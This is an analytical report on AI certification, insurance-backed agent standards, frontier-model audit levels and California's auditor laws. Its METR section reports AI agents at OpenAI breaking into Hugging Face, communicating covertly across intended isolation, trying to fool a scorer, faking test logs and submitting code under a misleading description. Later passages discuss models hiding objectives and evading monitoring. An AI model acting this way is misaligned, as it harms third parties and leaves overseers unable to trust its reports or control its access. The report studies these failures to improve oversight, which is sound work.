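AIUC's founders reply that bad certificates would cost them money, because an insurer has to pay when an agent it has approved causes harm. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which they say rewarded safer building and penalised recklessness. Tech Monitor reports that shipping insurers similarly set premiums using the ship classifications that Lloyd's Register first published in 1764.

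This is a better answer than TRUSTe had, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reports that AIUC works with some of the largest insurance companies to provide the policies, and *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, mentions Lloyd's of London. Suppose AIUC earns 25,000 a year by certifying a careless agent and arranging its insurance, and the agent costs its insurers 50,000 a year more than they collect in premiums. If AIUC bears the whole loss, it is 25,000 worse off and should refuse the agent. If its partners bear 90%, AIUC's share is only 5,000 and it comes out 20,000 ahead. In this example, AIUC has a financial reason to refuse only if it bears more than half the loss.

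The partners, however, have a reason to object because they have money at stake. They can look at their insurance claims, ask why certified agents keep failing, and stop offering cover. They are the kind of informed outsiders King and Lenox wanted for the chemical industry.

Insurers, unlike certifiers, can also charge risky customers more. Kvist told Goldman that the price of cover would reflect how safe the system is. If AIUC knows that an agent is barely adequate, it can grant the certificate and raise the premium. The insurance stays profitable if AIUC has judged the risk correctly, but the public sees the same certificate that an excellent agent would get. If a certified company doesn't buy insurance, AIUC faces no claims from it.

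Insurance could make penalties more effective, though. The Institute for Law & AI lists refusing to pay claims among the tools insurers use to control policyholders, along with audits, safety standards as a condition of cover, and premiums that vary with risk. A company that let its safeguards lapse after certification might therefore have to pay for an accident itself, which could cost far more than losing its certificate.

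None of this would work well for a label on licensed training data, because an insurer, like the issuer of a guarantee, pays nothing for a breach that nobody discovers.

### Quarterly tests of whatever the applicant chose

An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, and AIUC retests the agent at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. This is a good safeguard against falling standards, because an agent that became unsafe the day after a test would be retested within about three months, while ISO/IEC 42001 audits can be up to a year apart. But the certificate reflects the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results as well.

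The applicant has much more control over what AIUC tests. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a company decides which of its products count as agents and which one to submit, with which tools and data. The Cloud Security Alliance says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, but a company that mainly wants a certificate for its website has reason to submit its least risky one.

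Suppose a bank certifies an assistant that answers questions about opening hours and later gives it the power to move money between accounts. Because the product's name hasn't changed, a customer might reasonably think the certificate covers the new version. Zeltser recommends checking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also warns that paperwork alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls.

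### BSI's three schemes

On 14 October 2026 BSI launched three AI assessments, which Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes.

One of the three covers biometric systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as remote identification and emotion recognition. BSI reviews the technical documents, the provider's quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets. This comes closer than the other two to examining how a developer trained a model. It is a pilot because BSI hasn't yet received the designation it needs to issue certificates under the Act. Until it does, customers are paying for help preparing for the real assessment.

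Under another scheme, BSI tests finished applications built on large language models, such as chatbots and summarising tools. It can measure whether answers are correct and consistent with the facts, and how often they are toxic. The customer gets a report that lists the application's strengths and weaknesses.

The remaining scheme assesses how a company manages the risks of a particular AI product, using an American government framework and an ISO standard on AI risk. Companies that pass receive a certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust, which the other schemes don't award. The mark doesn't show that the developer had a licence for its training data. BSI also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, so its name beside a chatbot may be evidence about the company, the product's risk management or the quality of the chatbot's answers.

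BSI's research suggests that few buyers are ready to ask about that. Only 28% of the business leaders it surveyed knew what data sources their companies had used to train or run their AI models. BSI has an interest in publicising this problem because it sells services to address it, but Fairly Trained would struggle to sell a data label to the other 72%.

### Certify the people, the methods or the firms?

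Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) considered how to assure the quality of companies like these in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market but called the quality of their services "currently unclear". It compared three remedies but left out the certification of AI products.

The government preferred to start with professional certification or registration of the people who do the work, as in cybersecurity, so that employers and customers could see who had the right skills. The roadmap acknowledges that the necessary training barely exists and that an official register would be premature. The first step is therefore to form a group of industry and professional bodies to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework.

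Certifying methods, such as a procedure for testing a model for bias, would make results more consistent across companies. But it is slow and expensive, and small companies might not be able to afford it. DSIT also worried that certifying a method now would suggest a consensus that experts haven't reached, and would make the method harder to improve later.

Accrediting the assurance firms would give customers an independent check of each firm's competence and impartiality. DSIT objected that there were too few standards to accredit them against, while UKAS was still running its ISO/IEC 42001 pilot. That objection has weakened since UKAS finished the pilot and began accrediting certifiers. UKAS has also accredited PECB, which certifies individuals, for its ISO/IEC 42001 auditor qualification. In 2025, DSIT had found no accredited organisation offering certificates of competence in AI assurance.

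Starting with individual professionals makes sense for a young market, and someone who could lose a licence has a personal reason to refuse a dishonest client. But it does little about the main obstacle to checking training claims. According to DSIT's roadmap, assurance firms struggle to get information from the companies they assess, partly because those companies regard training data as a trade secret. DSIT's suggestions include secure computing environments where auditors could examine a system without taking its secrets away.

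### Competition between certificates

A company that finds one ISO/IEC 42001 certifier too strict can apply to another. Accreditation limits how lenient certifiers can be to win such customers, because they all need qualified auditors and must follow the same rules on audit time. They can still differ in how thoroughly they use that time. Since audit reports are confidential, buyers can't tell how thorough an audit was, and a certifier gains little by exceeding the minimum. Competition therefore probably pushes audits down towards the minimum that accreditation requires, and only enforcement by accreditation bodies stops them from falling below it.

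Applicants for AIUC-1 can shop around for an auditor now that Sensiba has provisional approval alongside Schellman, but they can't shop around for an easier technical test, because AIUC runs them all. When Schellman joined, Dattani said the partnership would make certification "faster and more efficient". Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports, the security audits AIUC-1 is modeled on, though Dattani's claim may be true and harmless.

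Competition between standards can raise quality if buyers understand how they differ. AIUC-1 includes product testing, which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require, and Zeltser advises buyers to look for both certificates. A bank that insisted on both would get more evidence than either provides alone. If it asked only whether a supplier was certified, the supplier could choose the cheaper certificate, and TRUSTe's success against the stricter BBBOnLine suggests that many suppliers would.

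AIUC's insurance business could eventually provide better evidence than either side of this argument has now. If its partners also insured uncertified agents and published the claims, researchers could compare the two groups, much as King and Lenox compared chemical plants. If certified agents had more claims per agent than uncertified ones with similar work and cover, that would point to the same problem Edelman found with TRUSTe's seal.

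## Outside safety audits: what a "safety tested" label could vouch for

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's procedures, and an AIUC-1 certificate covers one agent the applicant chooses. Neither was designed to show whether a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) is dangerous. Frontier developers increasingly invite outsiders to test their models for dangers, and a certifier could base a "safety tested" label on the results. The label could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

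### Four claims in two words

| What the label might claim | Evidence the certifier needs | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tested the model | A dated report naming the tester, the model version and the tests | Ability to query the model |
| The tests were good | Repeats of the developer's tests, and new tests that the certifier chose | Versions with safety filters off, the model's written reasoning, test logs |
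| The developer followed its own safety framework | Release checklists, records of decisions, interviews | Internal documents and staff |
| The model is safe | Evidence on every serious risk in real use, and an agreed limit on acceptable risk | The whole company, before and after release |

Confirming that somebody ran tests is easy, but a buyer learns little from it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessors who test a developer's safety conclusions with their own methods from those who add expertise or staff to the developer's testing. A label that mentioned "outside experts" would be accurate in both cases, though most buyers would assume the experts had checked the developer's conclusions.

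Good tests require more access. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, an evaluator needs a version without the filters that block such requests. Otherwise the model may score low only because the filters work, and an attacker may find a way around them. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power, and a way to confirm that the developer released the same model it submitted for testing.

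A safety framework is a document in which a developer says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model proves too capable. To check whether the developer followed it, an auditor has to read the records of the release decision and ask employees how they made it, because testing the model can't show this. Even then, the label means only as much as the framework, which the developer wrote, much as members of Responsible Care set their own targets.

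Nobody can currently certify that a frontier model is safe. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that both evaluators and AI companies think the science of evaluation is far from good enough to ensure that models always behave as people intend. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about how a model behaves in one setting by testing it in another. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said results are less accurate for a system of several agents than for a single model, because more things can vary.

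### A label that states how deep the check went

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Miles Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and the costs in the table are his group's rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | Main access | What the audit can miss |
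|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; the company's written statements | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; samples of training logs and data; decision records; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
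| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; detailed computing records; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

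At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests and checks whether the developer followed its release procedure. A label could then vouch for the quality of the tests and compliance with the framework, at least for the release examined. At AAL-3, the auditor could add that the developer had done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

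Auditors have to be more independent at each higher level. AAL-1 requires only ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 requires accredited auditors who don't depend on a single client and who wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3, funding for the audit has to come from someone other than the company being audited. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 would probably need government involvement.

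The level describes how confident the auditor is in the finding, not how good the developer's safeguards are. An auditor could establish with high assurance that the safeguards are very poor. A badge that read only "AAL-3" would therefore mislead buyers, who would take it for a high mark.

A label also has to state what the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways a correct finding can mislead. An auditor may examine the best-behaved product while the developer runs a riskier model internally, or test a chatbot before the developer gives it new tools. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe when combined, and a developer may protect its public service well but its model weights poorly. They want audit findings to lapse automatically when key assumptions no longer hold. This would make it harder for companies to apply an old certificate to a new version, provided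 someone tells the auditor about the change.

Audit levels differ greatly in how well they can check a claim about training data. At AAL-1, the auditor relies on the company's statements about training, as Fairly Trained does. At AAL-2, the auditor sees part of the data. If a developer used 1,000 datasets, two of them pirated, an auditor who checks 50 at random has just under a 10% chance of picking at least one pirated dataset. That is well below the 27.5% needed to deter an imitator in the invented licensed-data example. The auditor would have to check about 150 to reach that figure, and sampling can't find the pirated datasets if the developer leaves them off the list. The auditor gets all the data only at AAL-3, along with computing records that could reveal an undisclosed training run.

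In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. If large investments began soon, AAL-3 could possibly follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. The co-authors include employees of evaluation organisations and of AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, so some of them could gain from more auditing. But they openly acknowledge that existing practice is weak, and that AAL-1 reviews wouldn't count as audits under some other industries' standards. Even so, the cheapest AAL-1 review would cost 50 times Fairly Trained's highest annual fee.

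### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually open account of how the review worked, so it is a good test of what outsiders can learn.

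Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR, worked at OpenAI for six days between 29 July and 16 August. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to answer questions and fill gaps in the data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and tried to answer seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI had requested one of the questions, which was whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the misbehaviour.

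On the first two visits the team had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team also had a copy of the message board the agents used to communicate. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor of training data could similarly draw documents at random from the record of a training run and look for the licence to each.

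METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, found one another, and tried to fool the automatic scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

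These findings weaken the case for basing a label on test scores alone. If a third of the tasks are impossible, a low score may reflect the test rather than the model. The agents had also learned to falsify the record of a test by appearing to run one command while running another. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. Those it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but an auditor can't assume that a log is accurate just because the developer didn't alter it.

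OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as were OpenAI's safeguards, its internal inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

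OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the scope and terms of the review. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than a hundred. METR states that the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free credits to run OpenAI's models, and the team used about $400,000 worth. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), far too long for three people to read, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The same model accounted for roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. In METR's review, it missed a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between datasets in another. It also failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously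 by submitting a change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description. METR found no specific lie by the model but couldn't rule one out.

TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that one company provided the tool, funded the work and was its subject. It also quotes Greenblatt, who called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI, and Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who considered the time people spent on it "completely inadequate".

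The credits are a milder conflict of interest than TRUSTe's fees because METR couldn't keep them as profit. But they gave OpenAI a lot of control over how much the investigators could do. OpenAI raised the investigators' processing limit tenfold over the three visits, but it could have left the limit unchanged. The credits cost as much as AVERI expects an entire AAL-1 audit to cost, so an evaluator that had to buy them might not be able to afford a review like this one.

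METR also depends on OpenAI's goodwill. It acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with developers and that fear of discouraging future invitations affected some of its drafting and editing choices, though it stands by its conclusions. Redwood may be freer, as one of its members wrote in the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* thought OpenAI's terms were extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

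The investigators nevertheless published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so the review wasn't a whitewash. But it couldn't support a "safety tested" label. Although the investigators used internal records and interviews, which AVERI expects at AAL-2, they spent less time on site than a typical AAL-1 audit takes, and they didn't examine whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework.

### Evaluators who stay

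In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could solve some of METR's problems because they could watch a training run or a release decision as it happened, instead of arriving two weeks after an incident to study a period the company had picked. Depending on their powers, their work could resemble an AAL-3 audit.

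The promises leave those powers largely unspecified. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) summarises the difficulty. An evaluator may work in the developer's office and still lack permission to open the training logs, repeat a test or publish a finding. Working beside the developer's staff every day may also make an evaluator reluctant to criticise them.

In late September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm, which issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if developers had to use accredited auditors, but the question is fair. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's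 Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reported on 26 November that OpenAI was backing a bill in Congress to embed evaluators in frontier laboratories. It was still undecided who would license and pay them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an embedded evaluator's findings by then.

How evaluators are paid matters because a permanent evaluator has more to lose than a visiting one. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They also note that AI assessors may own shares in a developer or hope to work there later. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit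 and fund evaluators, because safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on outside firms they choose.

### Can a test prove that something is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from May, that even with better access and funding, tests that only observe what a model does can't verify some safety claims. Laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape human control and can't help cause a catastrophe. But a model that hides an objective throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

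They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under similar conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They examined seven laws and policies in detail and found none for which independent evaluators could get all the access needed to produce the required evidence. This result depends on their judgment of how much access each text implies and how much evaluators normally get. Singapore's AI Verify came out best because it breaks a general claim into parts that evaluators can test.

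Suppose one in ten models of a certain type has a hidden objective. If tests expose 60% of those models and never raise a false alarm, a pass lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to about 4%. If the models hide their objectives perfectly, the chance stays at 10%. Passing behavioural tests is therefore some evidence against a hidden objective unless concealment is perfect, but a certifier can't say how strong that evidence is, because nobody can count the models that fooled every test. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

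The word "cannot" in the paper's title is thus justified if verification means proof, but too strong if it means useful evidence. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for bias, robustness and showing that a model has a certain ability. In METR's review, for example, transcripts were enough to show that the agents could organise an attack.

Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to let evaluators look inside the model. A linear probe is a simple statistical test for a pattern in a model's internal activity, such as one that accompanies deception. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Activation patching replaces part of the model's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes. Evaluators could also compare a model before and after a stage of training.

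Those figures are impressive, but if a model rarely deceives, most of the probe's flags will be wrong. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, 100,000 responses will include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe will catch nearly all of them. It will also flag about 1,000 honest responses, so only one flag in eleven will be right. A clean result also doesn't rule out forms of deception that the probe's designers didn't anticipate. Seth and Sankarapu agree that such methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

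They also cite a game in which teams of auditors tried to uncover a hidden objective that other researchers had given a model. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team that had neither the tools nor access to the training data. Because that team lacked both, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the tools, and it supports giving auditors the training data at least as strongly as it supports giving them the tools.

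### Certifying what happens in use

Papakonstantinou and colleagues share the doubts about testing models. Their July 2026 proposal would instead have certifiers check whether a deployed system has produced good results for the people it affects. They compare AI to cars, which buyers trust because of how they perform on the road as well as how they were built. They also stress that companies can drop their internal procedures. Meta disbanded its responsible-AI team, and Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society division.

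Results are harder to fake than paperwork, but a certifier needs data to judge them. King and Lenox used compulsory emissions reports. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no standard, compulsory system for reporting AI failures, so a certifier would often have to get the data from the companies it was judging.

Another objection is that results come late. A certifier that had observed 300 similar deployments without a serious accident could be 95% confident only that the accident rate was below about one in a hundred. That assurance would be too weak for a model that might help someone make a weapon, and the developer might have replaced the model before the certifier had finished counting. Certifiers could get more data sooner by also counting near misses, as aviation authorities do, but they would still need tests before release.

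It is also hard to say who deserves the credit or blame. One hospital may use a diagnostic model carefully while another lets the model's output override its doctors' judgment. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would answer that a certificate should therefore cover the system in its setting. That is reasonable, but the certificate would then apply only to the hospital's system, and the developer couldn't honestly use it to promote the same model to a bank.

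Results can't replace evidence about process when people care about the process itself. A model trained on pirated textbooks might improve patients' health, and an outcome certificate would rightly record the improvement, but it would not show whether anyone had asked the textbooks' authors for permission. The July proposal partly addresses this by also requiring a baseline of good governance. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) likewise calls for assessing both process and outcomes at every stage of a system's life. It also requires evidence that the assessment method itself is usable and effective, a requirement many schemes would fail.

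For safety, process evidence is most useful before release, when a certifier can examine the tests and the developer's decisions. After release, the certifier can use outcome evidence to check whether those tests predicted incidents. If models with good AAL-2 findings later caused as many serious incidents as comparable models without them, the certifier should change its tests.

### Scope and consequences

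*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by Miranda Bogen and her co-authors at the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Any safety label must at least avoid these failures.

A label can fail the condition on scope without being false. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but it appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The same organisation also warns that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. A model could pass every test for bioweapons and hacking, carry a "safety tested" label, and still reject job applicants unfairly. AVERI's scheme is broader than most, since it covers misuse, unintended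 behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. None of these categories is specifically about discrimination, though unintended behaviour could include it. The label should name the risks the auditor examined.

Even within that scope, the tests may not measure what the assessors think they measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls reliable evaluations "notoriously difficult" to build, and ExploitGym's impossible tasks are an example of this difficulty.

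A $1 million audit is a minor expense for OpenAI but could keep a small competitor out of the market. This is one way audit rules could create the "regulatory moats" that Bogen and her colleagues fear. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 only for the most advanced developers, which reduces this risk.

According to Broadband Breakfast, Bogen objects that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools. METR could publish its findings but couldn't make OpenAI fix anything. A certifier could at least withdraw its label, but stronger penalties would have to come from contracts, insurers or the law.

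## US rules on who may audit frontier AI

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on AI assessors and auditors. Under SB 813, the state will designate expert assessors called independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an assessor or auditor. Illinois legislators, by contrast, voted to require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit, while setting only general standards for the auditors.

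### The legal shield in the first version of SB 813

California's SB 813 was originally about occupational therapists' patient records, but by March 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney had replaced its text with a plan for certifying AI (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The state attorney general would designate private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. These bodies would also withdraw certificates from any that no longer met the requirements.

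The incentive to seek certification was a complete defence in court if a certified system injured someone or damaged property, unless the harm was intentional. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, described this as near-total immunity and noted that it also covered companies that merely used the system.

Under ordinary negligence law, a company that fails to take reasonable care has to pay for the resulting harm, which gives it a reason to be careful. In an example from the committee's analysis, a company buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family couldn't have recovered damages from the car company or the developer. The bill would even have given such a company a reason not to look for dangers, so that nobody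 could later accuse it of causing harm on purpose.

If a developer is liable for damages, spending 10 on a repair that prevents 30 in damages leaves it 20 better off. If it has immunity, the same repair costs it 10 and saves it nothing, unless the certifier notices the fault and threatens to withdraw the certificate. Immunity therefore makes safety depend heavily on the certifier, and the Senate Judiciary Committee doubted that certifiers would be strict. They would compete for customers, and the worst penalty they faced was losing their designation. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of bodies would qualify.

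A group of academics and civil-society experts supported the bill because independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency, and because the bill gave developers an incentive to follow them. Business groups and lawyers for injured people opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and the technology trade group TechNet wanted the state to use existing standards bodies such as ISO. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a company could already tell a court it had followed a good safety standard, and argued that victims shouldn't lose their cases because of a poor one.

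In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but an injured person could overcome the assumption with evidence. This version protected only developers. If the presumption had halved the damages in the repair example, the repair would still have saved 15 for a cost of 10, so the developer would have had reason to make it. The committee approved the bill 10–0, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). In January 2026 McNerney removed the presumption and rewrote the bill around a state commission on AI standards.

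### What developers gain without the shield

The enacted law keeps a small part of the reward. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If the Consumer Attorneys were right about existing law, this gives developers little they didn't already have.

We can use the invented licensed-data label to show how much the legal effect matters. The label was worth 60 in the market. Complying honestly cost 45, faking compliance cost 5, and an imitator who got caught paid 200. The table adds an invented saving in legal costs for each version of the bill.

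| Legal effect of the certificate | Legal saving | Total value | Honest holder's gain | Chance of being caught that deters faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | 50 | 110 | 65 | 52.5% |
| Rebuttable presumption | 20 | 80 | 35 | 37.5% |
| Relevant evidence only | 5 | 65 | 20 | 30% |
| None | 0 | 60 | 15 | 27.5% |

A developer that would have to spend 70 to comply would apply under either of the first two rules but not under the enacted one. Removing immunity therefore deters some honest developers, but it also makes a false certificate less valuable. Removing it looks like the right choice because no certifier in the earlier sections could be confident of catching half of its imitators.

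A voluntary audit also carries a legal risk not shown in the table. If an auditor finds a serious fault and the developer doesn't fix it, a victim's lawyer may use the report as evidence that the developer knew. Developers that expect bad findings therefore have less reason to invite an auditor than those that expect good ones, and SB 813 lets them go without an audit. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough incentive to seek certification. That may be true for a company selling to hospitals, but the experimental evidence on AI labels is weak and gives little reason to expect such trust from the general public.

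### How the state will choose verifiers

The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations. The agency must also set out how organizations can apply and how it will decide whether to suspend or remove one. No organization can be designated yet, and the law sets no deadline for the first designation.

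An applicant will have to describe its qualifications and the tests and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Grounds for suspension or removal will include false statements in applications or audit reports, poor records, and lapses in cybersecurity.

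A verifier may accept a market-rate fee from the developer it assesses, but neither the fee nor its size may depend on the result. Fairly Trained's pricing would probably break this rule, because only applicants that pass owe an annual fee. The rule removes the most direct reward for a favourable finding, but an indirect one remains because the developer can hire a more lenient verifier next time.

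Each designated organization must report every year to the agency and the legislature, beginning at least 12 months after its designation. The report covers its methods and any changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence. The organization may redact trade secrets and security details but must explain why. The law doesn't require it to report how many models it assessed or how many did badly. Those figures would help outsiders spot a verifier that approves everybody.

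An earlier draft came closer to creating a label. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the June 2026 version, in which a seven-member commission would have written two sets of standards. A system would have met the "minimum compliance standard" by obeying state law, and the "advanced safety standard" by substantially exceeding the law's requirements. The verifiers would have specialised in the advanced standard, which could easily have become the basis of a public badge.

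The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet feared that each state would define "exceeds compliance" differently. The legislature dropped the commission and the two-tier system. Instead, working groups will help the agency identify standards. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

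### The auditor register

AB 1405 applies to a wider group than the designated experts. From 1 January 2029, no one may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit in California without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The rule applies only to covered audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

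Auditors would probably have to register if they check whether a frontier developer follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish, or if they check the procedures behind a developer's compulsory disclosure of its training data. Fairly Trained probably wouldn't have to, because no state law requires developers to license all their data. METR's investigation at OpenAI probably wouldn't require registration either, because it concerned what the agents did and why, not compliance with a Californian law.

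An auditor can register without an exam by giving the agency its business details, any accreditations, the laws it audits against, the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information and issues a number, which the auditor must display in its advertising. A buyer can look up a registered auditor as easily as an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, but only accreditation involves an inspection of the certifier's work.

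The independence rules are more demanding:

- An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business or personal employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. An ordinary audit fee doesn't count as such a tie.
- It can't audit a system or control that it materially helped to design, build or run.
- Its staff can't seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.
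- It can't assign someone who was responsible for the audited matter as the client's employee within the past 12 months.

The second rule could cause trouble for schemes like AIUC-1, whose owner helps applicants close gaps and then tests the result. An auditor may recommend a fix, and AB 1405 calls for audit reports to do so where appropriate, but the auditor may not carry out the fix and then audit it. The third rule is weaker than in earlier versions, which banned auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. An employee can now accept a job with the client within days of finishing the audit.

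Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and reporting by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it passes the case to the state accountancy board.

After an audit, the client receives a signed report that must describe the scope, the findings and any evidence or access the auditor lacked. The last item would be useful to buyers because it could reveal that an auditor never saw the training data. But AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so a developer could advertise that it had passed an audit by a registered auditor without disclosing what evidence or access the auditor lacked.

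### Enforcement, and a ban that disappeared

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists a ban on auditors knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report. The ban was in the 2025 version, but the legislature removed it before enactment. Other duties partly address the same misconduct. The law requires objective judgment, which an auditor who knowingly falsifies a report can hardly be exercising. Auditors must also sign a statement that the audit followed the law, and signing it falsely would be hard to defend. An explicit ban would still have been easier to enforce than an argument built from these duties.

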